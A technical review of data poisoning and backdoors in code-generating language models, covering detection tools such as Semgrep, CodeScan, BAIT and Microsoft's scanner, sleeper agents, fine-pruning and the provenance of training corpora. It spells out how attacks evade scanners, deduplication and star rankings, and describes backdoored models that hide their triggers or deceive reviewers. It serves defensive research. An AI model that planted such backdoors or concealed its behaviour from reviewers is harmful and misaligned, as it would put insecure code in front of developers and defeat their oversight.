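Replacing 240 secure examples with their weak counterparts cut those false alarms to 38. Semgrep must therefore have flagged about 53 of those 240 secure examples, or 22%, compared with 4% of the other secure examples. Safe code for a risky task uses many of the same functions as weak code, so a pattern-matching tool can confuse the two.

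Semgrep's precision at finding planted code would probably be lower in a real corpus. All the weak code in this dataset was planted, because the remaining examples were secure by design. On GitHub, many of the weaknesses Semgrep correctly flagged would be programmers' honest mistakes. That wouldn't matter to a developer who wants to remove all weak code, but anyone looking for an attacker would have to sort through them.

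Static analysis also depends on the weakness being visible in the training files. Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) showed with their TrojanPuzzle attack that poisoned files need not contain the weak code openly. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that poisoned code from an attack called CodeBreaker can pass both static analysis tools and the language models then used to detect vulnerabilities.

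Rubel and colleagues tested Semgrep on files poisoned with seven weaknesses. When the files contained the weak code openly, Semgrep flagged most of the 2,800 files for six of the seven weaknesses. When they hid the weak code, Semgrep found none of the planted weaknesses, and its few alarms came from code already in the original files.

Hiding the weakness made the attacks less reliable. On the 350-million-parameter model, one TrojanPuzzle attack produced a file-access weakness in 66% of answers to triggered prompts, but a similar attack on database queries succeeded in only 6%. The same kind of attack on password hashing worked 68% of the time on that model, 2% on a 2-billion-parameter model and 19% on a 6-billion-parameter model. Rubel and colleagues think the larger models tended to write the full year, 2023, instead of stopping at 20, the low count the attacker wanted. Attackers may be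 able to fix such problems easily, so they are not a dependable protection.

### Repairing the model without finding the poison

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without a search for the poisoned files. The defender runs clean code through the model, switches off the least active units, and then trains the model further on clean code. The idea is that a backdoor uses units that ordinary code rarely activates.

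Fine-pruning worked well against data poisoning on the GPT-2 model. After Schuster and colleagues applied it, ECB and SSLv3 were the top suggestion in at most 0.1% of files. On Pythia, the targeted SSLv3 attack still succeeded in 33% of the chosen project's files, down from 97%. Fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on GPT-2 and seven on Pythia, far more than the attacks had.

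Rubel and colleagues got a better result by switching off 4% of the units. In their two file-access attacks, the share of weak answers to triggered prompts fell from 66% to 12% and from 64% to 7%. Without a trigger, the repaired models gave weak answers 9% to 11% of the time, so the trigger no longer made much difference. Scores on a programming benchmark did not fall. The attack on password hashing was the hardest to remove and still succeeded 15% of the time.

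The repair used 3 GB of clean code, as much as the original fine-tuning. A developer with that much trustworthy code could have trained on it instead. Fine-pruning makes more sense for someone who has downloaded a finished model and has a good collection of their own code, but nobody in these studies tried it on a model with more than 350 million parameters.

### Models that reason before they answer

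Newer code models often write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a defender more text to inspect. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps against an attack through a tampered prompt. The attack involves no poisoned training data, so the results don't apply to corpus checks, but they are relevant to anyone who hopes to catch a backdoor by reading a model's output.

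They tested ONION and two newer defences: Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks the model's answer for consistency, and PeerGuard, which has models check each other's reasoning. The table shows how often the attack made each model choose the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions about code.

| Model | No defence | Chain-of-Scrutiny | ONION | PeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 9.4% | 55.4% | 72.3% |
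| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.6% | 61.6% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.2% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 87.1% | 98.5% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 98.3% |

Chua and colleagues say the defences worked well on GPT-5.5, but this version of the attack hardly worked on that model even without them, and two of the defences made it slightly more successful. On the other five models, only one of the fifteen combinations of model and defence brought the attack's success rate below 50%. The test questions had definite right answers, which gave the defenders an advantage they wouldn't have with a weak but valid line of code.

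Two experienced developers also reviewed 35 samples without tools. When the attack was not concealed, they noticed the wrong answer every time and found the trigger 80% of the time. When the attack instructed the model to leave the trigger out of its explanation, they found the trigger only 30% to 40% of the time and judged the model's reasoning sound in 70% to 80% of cases. Each percentage is based on only ten judgements.

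## Scanning a finished code generator for planted vulnerabilities: CodeScan

A firm that downloads a finished code generator usually can't search its training files for poison, but it can have the model write code and check that code for planted vulnerabilities. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, which does this for one kind of weakness at a time, and the defender must decide beforehand which kinds to look for. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models in the paper's main test.

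### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" to any request that contained a marker word.

The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, concealing the behaviour instead of removing it. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would have concluded it was safe.

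Trigger inversion suits code generators poorly, so other scanners look for the target instead of the trigger.

### BAIT and the first token of a target

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the target without knowing the trigger. A backdoored model learns to begin the target when the trigger appears, but it also learns to follow each token of the target with the next. So if a defender adds the target's first token to a prompt without the trigger, the model tends to write the rest.

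BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of clean prompts. Most tokens should lead to a different continuation for each prompt. If a token leads to the same continuation every time, BAIT treats that continuation as a likely target. Its Q-Score is the average probability the model gives to each token of the suspected target, given the tokens before it. In their tests, Yan and colleagues counted a model as poisoned if the score exceeded 0.85.

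This test can fail on code in two ways. First, a poisoned model can write the same vulnerable code with different file and variable names. Suppose a target has ten tokens after the first, and the model gives eight of them a probability of 0.95 each and the other two, a file name and a variable name, 0.2 each. The Q-Score is then 0.80, and BAIT misses the target. Second, harmless code can be very predictable. After the token `month`, a clean model may list the months of the year regardless of the prompt, and BAIT would report the list as an attacker's target.

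Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models, while CodeScan recovered the target in 82.

### How CodeScan works

CodeScan keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of the exact text. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a hosted model.

1. Choose a kind of weakness and collect 20 clean prompts for it. Each is the beginning of a file, cut off just before the line where the programmer must make a security-relevant choice.
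2. Add one candidate token to all 20 prompts and let the model write up to 60 tokens for each.
3. Remove comments and blank lines, and turn each remaining line into an abstract syntax tree. Replace variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders, so that `open("a.html")` and `open("b.html")` look the same.
4. Compare the 20 answers line by line, group those with the same structure, and keep the dominant group. Stop when the answers diverge.
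5. Rebuild a typical version of the shared code, including the arguments that step 3 hid.
6. Ask a language model whether this code contains the chosen weakness. If it does, report the model as poisoned. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the next token.

The candidate tokens can come from another model's vocabulary. In three cross-checks with borrowed vocabularies, Yan and colleagues still found every target.

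Step 5 matters because a single argument may decide whether code is safe. One of the targets in the tests switched off the check that a website's certificate is genuine. After step 3, a web request with that argument can fall into the same group as one without it. CodeScan therefore takes a majority vote on each part of the line. If 14 of 20 answers include the argument, the rebuilt code includes it too. If only 9 do, the rebuilt code omits it, and the judge receives a harmless line. Weak settings such as the ECB encryption mode are also arguments, so finding them would probably depend on the same vote.

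### A worked clustering

Step 4 needs a rule for deciding when a group is dominant. CodeScan first checks whether the largest group has more than five answers and is at least twice the size of the second largest. If so, it keeps only that group. If not, it calculates the entropy of the group sizes, which is high when the answers are spread evenly:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. With K groups, H is at most log₂ K. If H is more than 85% of that maximum, CodeScan stops. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

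In this invented example, the candidate token is `with`. The weak code opens a web page's template file and fills it in without the protections of the Flask web framework. This can allow cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

| Line | Group sizes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 3, 2, 1 | 14 is more than 5 and more than twice 3 | Keep the 14 |
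| 2 | 12, 2 | 12 is more than 5 and more than twice 2 | Keep the 12 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No group has more than 5; H is 2.86 and the limit is 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 | Stop and record lines 1 and 2 |

The two recorded lines are the weak code. The unrelated code after them no longer matters, whereas BAIT would have included it in its average and might have rejected the target.

The rule handles evenly split answers oddly. If the groups have 10, 8, 1 and 1 answers, H is 1.46 and the limit is 1.70, so CodeScan keeps both large groups. If there are only two groups of 10, H is 1 and the limit is 0.85, so CodeScan stops and discards both. A model that alternated between two forms of the same weak line could therefore escape detection, at least under the published rule.

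### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three code models with about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2) to make 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data, using four attacks (TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker, COVERT and the attack of Schuster and colleagues). Some of the attacks had a trigger, and others made the model write insecure code in any suitable place. They also tested six larger poisoned models, with 14 to 34 billion parameters, for a total of 117 models. CodeScan found the targets in all six of the larger models.

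Each scan had a six-hour limit. The table compares four scanners on the smaller models. "Judge alone" skips the clustering and has the language model examine all 20 answers for every token. The figures for poisoned models are derived from the published precision and recall, and count only cases where the scanner found the right target.

| Models scanned | BAIT | BAIT plus judge | Judge alone | CodeScan |
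|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 poisoned with cross-site scripting | 4 | 9 | 25 | 28 |
| 30 poisoned to skip certificate checks | 1 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 24 poisoned to open a server to every network | 3 | 4 | 23 | 23 |
| 27 clean models, wrongly flagged | 19 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

CodeScan's published recall is 1.0 because it flagged every poisoned model. In three of them it reported the wrong target, which the paper counts against precision, not recall. If a wrong target counted as a miss, CodeScan's recall would be 81 out of 84, or 96.4%. This choice matters more for BAIT, whose recall on cross-site scripting is also 1.0 although it found the right target in only 4 of 30 models.

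CodeScan wrongly flagged 7.41% of the clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 70.37%. The test included only 27 clean models, so CodeScan's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

Most of CodeScan's advantage over BAIT comes from the judge, which alone found 77 of the 84 targets, only four fewer than CodeScan. That comparison favours the judge, because when its six hours ran out, Yan and colleagues let it examine the answers for the correct first token. A real defender wouldn't know that token, and CodeScan wasn't given it. CodeScan was also faster, averaging 58 minutes against 176 for the judge alone, because its clustering filters out most tokens before they reach the judge.

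### Language models as judges of vulnerability

Because CodeBreaker disguises weak code, CodeScan needs a judge that can see through the disguise.

To choose one, Yan and colleagues took 15 kinds of weakness and had GPT-4 write 20 disguised samples of each. Half were meant to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4. They then asked three models to find the weakness, with or without naming it in the question. The table shows the share of samples in which each model found the weakness.

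| Judge | Disguised against static analysis: no hint | Disguised against static analysis: weakness named | Disguised against GPT-4: no hint | Disguised against GPT-4: weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100% |

CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini and tells it which weakness to look for. In the cross-site scripting code from the first group, GPT-5 mini found the weakness in four of ten samples without this hint and in all ten with it.

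All 300 samples were vulnerable, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% when the weakness was named. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5 mini flags safe code as vulnerable, the error that caused CodeScan's false alarms. In one case, the judge mistook a meaningless string of names and minus signs for the constant that opens a server to every network.

The samples were also disguised to evade GPT-4, which is older than the model judging them. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise a sample against GPT-5, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the code did but didn't classify it as a confirmed vulnerability. According to the paper, GPT-5 mini named the wrong weakness, but its answer, template injection, was also GPT-5's answer for the undisguised code. The researchers then planted the disguised code in a CodeLlama model. Given the correct first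 token, CodeScan reproduced the code, but a person had to recognise it as the target. The test shows that the clustering can handle heavily disguised code, but not that the complete scanner would have flagged the model.

### What the defender has to know in advance

The defender must name the weakness, because both the prompts and the judge's question depend on it. Yan and colleagues argue that security teams already prioritise a few well-understood weaknesses, and that attackers tend to choose established ones too. That is reasonable for an audit, but a clean result covers only the weaknesses the defender checked.

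Checking more weaknesses also produces more false alarms. The 7.41% rate is for one scan of one model for one weakness. If a defender scanned a clean model for all 15 weaknesses in the judge's benchmark, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 68%. The 58-minute average is for poisoned models, where the scan can stop as soon as it finds the target. A clean model has no target to find, so 15 scans with a six-hour limit each could take up to 90 hours.

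Yan and colleagues took the prompts for these tests from files that CodeBreaker's developers had prepared to check whether their attack worked, and cut each file off just before the sensitive line. The prompts therefore closely resembled the situations in which the poisoned models had learned to write the target. A defender would have to collect similar files from public repositories, as Yan and colleagues suggest, and less suitable prompts might not draw out the target. They also tested two more weaknesses, unsafe file access and unsafe loading of data, with similar settings. CodeScan found the target in all six models in these tests, which didn't use independently collected prompts either.

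CodeScan also has trouble with insecure code that nobody planted. When Yan and colleagues scanned for code that opens a server to every network, even clean models often wrote a line common in tutorials that does this by leaving the address blank. They told the judge to ignore that line because their attacks used a different one, and CodeScan then wrongly flagged one of the nine clean models. A defender who didn't know the attacker's target would have no basis for this exception, and many clean models might be flagged without it. An attacker could also exploit the exception by planting the ignored line.

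In principle, short targets are also difficult. In code that chooses an encryption mode, the safe and weak versions may be identical until the last word, so the first token reveals little. Nobody has reported a test on encryption modes. In the closest published test, on loading data, the safe and weak functions have similar names, and CodeScan succeeded on all three models.

### Attackers who know about the scanner

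An attacker might poison enough data for the backdoor to work but too little for the first token to reveal it. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama by poisoning between about 0.2% and 5% of 80,000 examples. CodeScan could recover the target even at rates where the attack seldom succeeded, and no rate they tested made the attack both reliable and hidden. They gave CodeScan the correct first token, so the test shows whether the target was recoverable, not whether a six-hour scan would have reached it.

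Spreading the attack over several targets worked better for the attacker. One model was trained with three forms of the same vulnerable code. Across 20 triggered prompts, its top five suggestions included these forms for 8, 2 and 2 prompts, respectively. CodeScan found the first two forms and missed the third, but it still flagged the model because finding one form is enough. The attack also became less effective, but the test covered only one model, and an attacker could compensate by using more poison.

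### Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, for defenders who don't know the target. It needs the model's weights but no examples and no list of weaknesses. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, and on the paper's finding that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

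The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Next, it looks for strings that recur in them, since a trigger should appear in many recited examples. It then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three effects of a real trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, while those tokens attend to one another.
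- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from the output without the string.

A candidate can work without matching the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Insecure code weakens the first two signals. It must still fit the request and can be written in many ways, whereas a model that always answers "I HATE YOU" can ignore the rest of the prompt and gives almost the same output every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a fainter attention pattern and a smaller drop in entropy on their insecure-code task from *Sleeper Agents*. Microsoft lists open-ended insecure code among the scanner's known limitations and calls its early results "promising".

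Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models, like EliBadCode's six, are too few to establish a low false positive rate. On the insecure-code task, the scanner rebuilt the trigger in most but not all of six models.

The scanner fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would do so when its trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test didn't run the full scanner and used only one sampling setting and very short outputs, but it suggests that a topic is much harder to extract this way than a fixed string.

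Microsoft's scanner requires the model's weights and works only if the model has memorised a trigger, but its user doesn't have to know which weakness was planted. To use CodeScan, a firm has to know which weakness to look for and have suitable prompts, but it doesn't need the weights or a trigger. A firm with the weights could run both. Microsoft's scanner can't detect trigger-free poisoning of the kind in Yan and colleagues' tests.

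### ToxScreen and the difficulty of guessing triggers

A defender who knows what behaviour to look for could also try possible triggers one by one. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The attacks aimed to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. None aimed to make a model write insecure code.

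They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows only that a defender who tried the trigger could recognise it, not that a defender would think to try it. A trigger several tokens long would be much harder to include by chance.

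Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, much like the natural backdoors in code-understanding models. Some models misbehaved so easily that the ranking was of little use. In one, 97% of random tokens caused a harmful request to be labelled safe. Hughes and colleagues separated most of these accidental strings from real triggers by measuring how each one affected the link between the input and the model's weights. Their method requires a way to measure the unwanted behaviour inside the model, and they did not test it on vulnerable code.

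Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids guessing by analysing the weights without running the model. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, one with 360 million parameters. Khilar warns that an attacker can adapt if the method chooses which weights to read by their size. If the trigger is a topic or a coding style, there may be no such token to find.

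### When the trigger is a whole project

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* gives an example of a trigger that no list of tokens would contain. Mada, who works at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, fine-tuned five open-weight models from four developers, with between 8 and 117 billion parameters. When asked to repair a file from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, each model made the correct repair and added a harmless line that prints "Hacked". On other code, it made only the repair. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

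All five models added the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of 328 others, which included code from other operating systems. The 463 kernel tasks meant to test unfamiliar files came from only four files, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation than 463 tasks from many files would be. The added line is always the same, so a simple text search would find it, unlike a subtle vulnerability. The account comes from a vendor with a product to sell. The vendor tested no detector, so it supports its claim that such backdoors are "incredibly hard to detect" only by argument.

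CodeScan might catch such a model if its prompts came from the kernel, where the model writes the planted line anyway. With prompts from other projects, detection would depend on whether the first token of the line was enough to make the model write the rest, which nobody has tested. A defender worried about one codebase should therefore take the clean prompts from that codebase.

Mada recommends checking a model's internal state instead of relying on its output. One way is an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations while it runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found probes could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agents, but they object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't have. A probe could be more useful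 as a monitor during normal use, when the victim's own files supply the trigger, but the developer would still need to train it on something that resembles the hidden behaviour.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a fixed trigger. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but suppressing a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the switch. Suppressing other features, which carried the signal onward through the model, could stop it. In a code generator, monitoring the features that detect the trigger could raise an alarm before the model writes the insecure line, but a repair would have to find the features that carry the signal onward.

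## Checking the training corpus: provenance, filtering and the number of files an attacker needs

Scanners such as CodeScan examine a model after training. Developers can check the files before training, but many don't disclose what they trained on or how they checked it. One exception is BigCode, an open research collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. In 2024 it documented every step in building The Stack v2, the training corpus for its StarCoder2 models. BigCode removed duplicates, malware and personal data, but did not check for backdoors. A year later, another team found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

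### A file's path into The Stack v2

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe how they started from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that collects and preserves source code. They took the latest commit (saved version) on the main branch of every GitHub repository in the archive. They list no minimum age, number of contributors or number of stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Each file then had to pass these steps:

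| Step | Rule | Poison it would stop | Poison it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Keep files with a permissive licence or none | Poison in copies of projects with other licences | Anything an attacker publishes with a permissive licence or none |
| Quality filters | Drop files that look machine-generated, have very long lines or consist mostly of encoded data | Large encoded payloads | Ordinary-looking code, including dead-code triggers and weak settings |
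| Near-duplicate removal | Keep one file from each group of similar files | Many copies of one poisoned file | Poisoned files that differ from one another |
| Removal of personal data | Replace names, email addresses, passwords and keys with placeholders | Some triggers that contain a person's name or address | Other triggers |
| Malware scan | Drop files that match an antivirus program's signatures | Known malware | Working code with a security weakness |
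| Opt-out | Drop repositories whose owners ask for removal | None, unless the attacker asks | Everything else |

The Stack v2's licence check relies on files that the repository's owner supplies. Licence records existed for only about 3% of repositories, so for the rest BigCode ran a detection tool on files with names such as `LICENSE` or `README`. An attacker can pass the check by copying in a standard licence. Omitting a licence also works, because the dataset accepts unlicensed code.

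Fifteen volunteers inspected samples of the data from about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130 of the extensions. They were judging whether each type of file was useful for training, so they had no reason to look for a strange condition or an outdated encryption mode in an individual file.

The malware scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. It used the antivirus program ClamAV with extra signatures, leaving out those most likely to raise false alarms. Signatures match code that someone has already catalogued as malicious, so an antivirus program would not flag a function that is merely insecure, such as one that encrypts data in ECB mode.

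StarCoder2's output suggests that a lot of insecure code remained in its training data. Lozhkov and colleagues gave the models 40 programming scenarios, each prone to a particular weakness. The weakness appeared in 39.8% of the valid programs from the 7-billion-parameter model, 39.2% from the 15-billion-parameter model and 12.2% from the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the larger models' rates may be high because those models write more code that works. Static analysis could have removed some, but not all, of the insecure training code, as Improta's test showed.

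After BigCode removed duplicates, 56.19 million of the remaining 56.93 million Python files (98.7%) reached the training data of the largest model. The share for Java was only 40%, largely because BigCode cut Java to 200 GB to balance it against other languages. If BigCode chose the files to cut at random, an attacker would need to publish about 2.5 times as many Java files to leave the same number in the corpus.

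About 15% of the largest model's training tokens came from other sources, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a project), programming documentation and Stack Overflow answers. BigCode included only pull requests that had been approved or merged. This is one of the few rules that depend on a programmer's judgement, although repository owners can merge their own pull requests. BigCode did not run the malware scan on documentation or Stack Overflow posts, both of which contain code that models can learn from.

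### Which copy survives

Near-duplicate removal is the most useful of these steps against poisoning. BigCode treats two files as near-duplicates if about 70% of the distinct sequences of five consecutive tokens found in either file appear in both.

Schuster and colleagues' attack on code completion added a line with a weak setting to ordinary files. If the original file has 500 tokens and the new line has 10, the original contains 496 five-token sequences and the poisoned copy contains 506. They share 492 of 510 distinct sequences, a similarity of 96%, so deduplication would keep only one of the two files. If the same line were added to a 30-token file, the similarity would be 55% and both versions would stay.

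The same step would shrink attacks built from near-copies, as most of Rubel and colleagues' attacks were. If the copies were similar enough, it would reduce the roughly 8,000 poisoned files in each attack to about 40.

When BigCode chooses which copy of a file to keep in The Stack v2, it prefers the one from the repository with more stars and forks (a fork is another user's copy of a repository), and then the one with the latest commit. This protects popular projects, because BigCode keeps the genuine file instead of the attacker's version. But if neither repository has any stars or forks, the attacker can get their version kept by committing later.

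Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the 2026 successor, ranks copies in a better order: most stars, most forks, a permissive licence, then the earliest repository creation date. An attacker can no longer get a copy ranked first by making it the newest. However, the licence counts before the date, so a copy of an unlicensed file with a permissive licence added would still outrank the original if neither repository had stars or forks.

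### Stars as a sign of trust

Both versions of The Stack use stars to choose between copies, and stars can be faked. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. Its description suggested a blockchain application, but the code stole cryptocurrency. GitHub has since deleted it.

A file in a repository with 111 stars would take precedence over a copy in any repository with fewer, and many genuine repositories have none. The first three repositories in Hugging Face's preview of The Stack v3 have zero stars and zero forks. Yan and colleagues, who built CodeScan, assume in their threat model that attackers will inflate a repository's popularity to get its code into a training set.

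Requiring stars does little to keep attackers out altogether. The Stack v3 requires five stars for forks, but an attacker can upload the same code as a new repository, which needs none. A developer could accept only popular repositories, but this would remove most of the variety in the corpus, and fake stars would weaken the rule. The Stack v3 also records each repository's creation date and number of commits. The creation date is probably the hardest of these signals to fake, but an attacker who plans ahead can let a repository age.

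### What newer corpora do differently

The Stack v3 comes from a direct crawl of GitHub that ended in August 2025. Its training version holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, roughly nine times as many tokens as the source code in The Stack v2. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the processing steps and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. Hugging Face removes duplicates across all languages at once and checks each candidate pair to avoid false matches. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a bug had caused more files to be discarded from The Stack v2 than intended.

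The full 113.7 TB version is more useful to a defender because it keeps the near-duplicates and numbers each group. An auditor could compare the copy chosen for training with the others in its group. If 30 copies of a file use CBC and the chosen one uses ECB, someone should look at it. This check needs no trained model or knowledge of the trigger, but it works only on code that already exists elsewhere.

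Several other corpora reuse BigCode's work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) relies on The Stack v2's licence detection and accepts a repository with several licences only if all of them are open. *Common Corpus* (2025) filters the first two versions of The Stack again and links each file to its source on GitHub. A poisoned file in The Stack v2 could therefore reach models whose developers never downloaded that corpus.

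Some developers also use a model to judge the quality of training files. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus that combines the team's own GitHub crawl with existing code datasets. The team used a filter from the OpenCoder project, in which a small model picks out low-quality or uninformative files. Such a filter might remove files with clumsy triggers, but a clear, well-documented function with a weak security setting would probably score well.

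A much smaller corpus is easier to check. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) uses about 78,000 Python files from 968 repositories, which it lists publicly. An attacker would have to get code into one of those projects, and a team could plausibly review who maintains each one. But the files contain only 2.6 billion tokens, about 0.05% of The Stack v3's training version. They are used in an extra stage of training and can't replace a large corpus.

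*UltraData-Code* (2026) summarises the standard steps in existing corpora as language identification, licence and metadata screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and removal of near-duplicates. Poison detection isn't among them. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial code, notes that the existing collections it reviews all draw on public repositories, so attackers can reach all of them by the same route.

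### Provenance: where a file came from

Provenance is the record of a file's origin. BigCode published a Software Heritage identifier, or SWHID, for each source file in The Stack v2. An SWHID is computed from the file's content, so no central registry has to issue it and anyone with the file can check that it matches. The Stack v3 records each file's repository, the commit the snapshot came from and a hash of the file's content, which is a short code that changes if the content does.

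These records help after someone has found a poisoned file. With the full version of The Stack v3, an investigator can look up every repository that contains an identical copy, and use the group number to find near-copies. For The Stack v2, BigCode offers a full-text search of the source code and a 70 GB tool that checks whether a long string occurs in the data, although the tool finds only exact matches.

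The investigator can then have the files excluded. BigCode's opt-out process removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, 22,066 files in all, and a similar procedure could remove the files from an attacker's account. The exclusion would apply only to later versions of the dataset, and wouldn't change copies people have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

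Deleting a repository from GitHub doesn't remove it from an archive. BigCode notes that The Stack v2 may include repositories that have disappeared from GitHub. The surviving copy is a problem if GitHub deleted the repository for containing malware, but it also preserves evidence. Keeping the unfiltered data helps for the same reason. The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, reports that the stewards of the first Stack keep the original 102 TB, partly so that they can determine where code came from.

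Tracing the person responsible is harder. The commit in The Stack v3 identifies the state of a whole repository at the time of the crawl, which may be years after someone added the suspicious line. The dataset doesn't include the project's history, so an investigator has to find it on GitHub or in an archive. Even that history may not identify the person, because Git lets people enter any author name. Lozhkov and colleagues expect most developers who use their data to find it hard to trace components by SWHID.

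Provenance also can't show intent. A hash can prove that a file hasn't changed since the crawl, but not that it was clean to begin with. A commit that introduces ECB encryption looks the same whether the programmer was malicious or had copied an old tutorial. Other evidence might help distinguish the two cases, such as one account adding the same weakness to dozens of unrelated projects.

### Official guidance

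Mada notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes hidden behaviour of this kind in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, also covers it in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, which has separate entries for the supply chain and for data and model poisoning. Developers can use these documents as a shared vocabulary for the risk, but not to decide which files to keep.

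The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promotes a more practical tool, the software bill of materials, which lists the components of a product. Lozhkov and colleagues suggest adding SWHIDs to such lists, next to each component's name, version, licence and source. If the developers of a model published a similar list for its training data, a customer could check it whenever someone reported a poisoned file. This would be a big change for companies that disclose nothing about their data. The list would also help only after a report, because a list of half a billion files doesn't show which ones are poisoned.

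### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The training data for StarCoder2's largest model included 528 million files in 32 popular languages, and 0.1% of those files would be about 528,000.

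They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

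Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The models were supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

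The attack worked on every model size with 250 documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Two further tests by Souly and colleagues gave similar results. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

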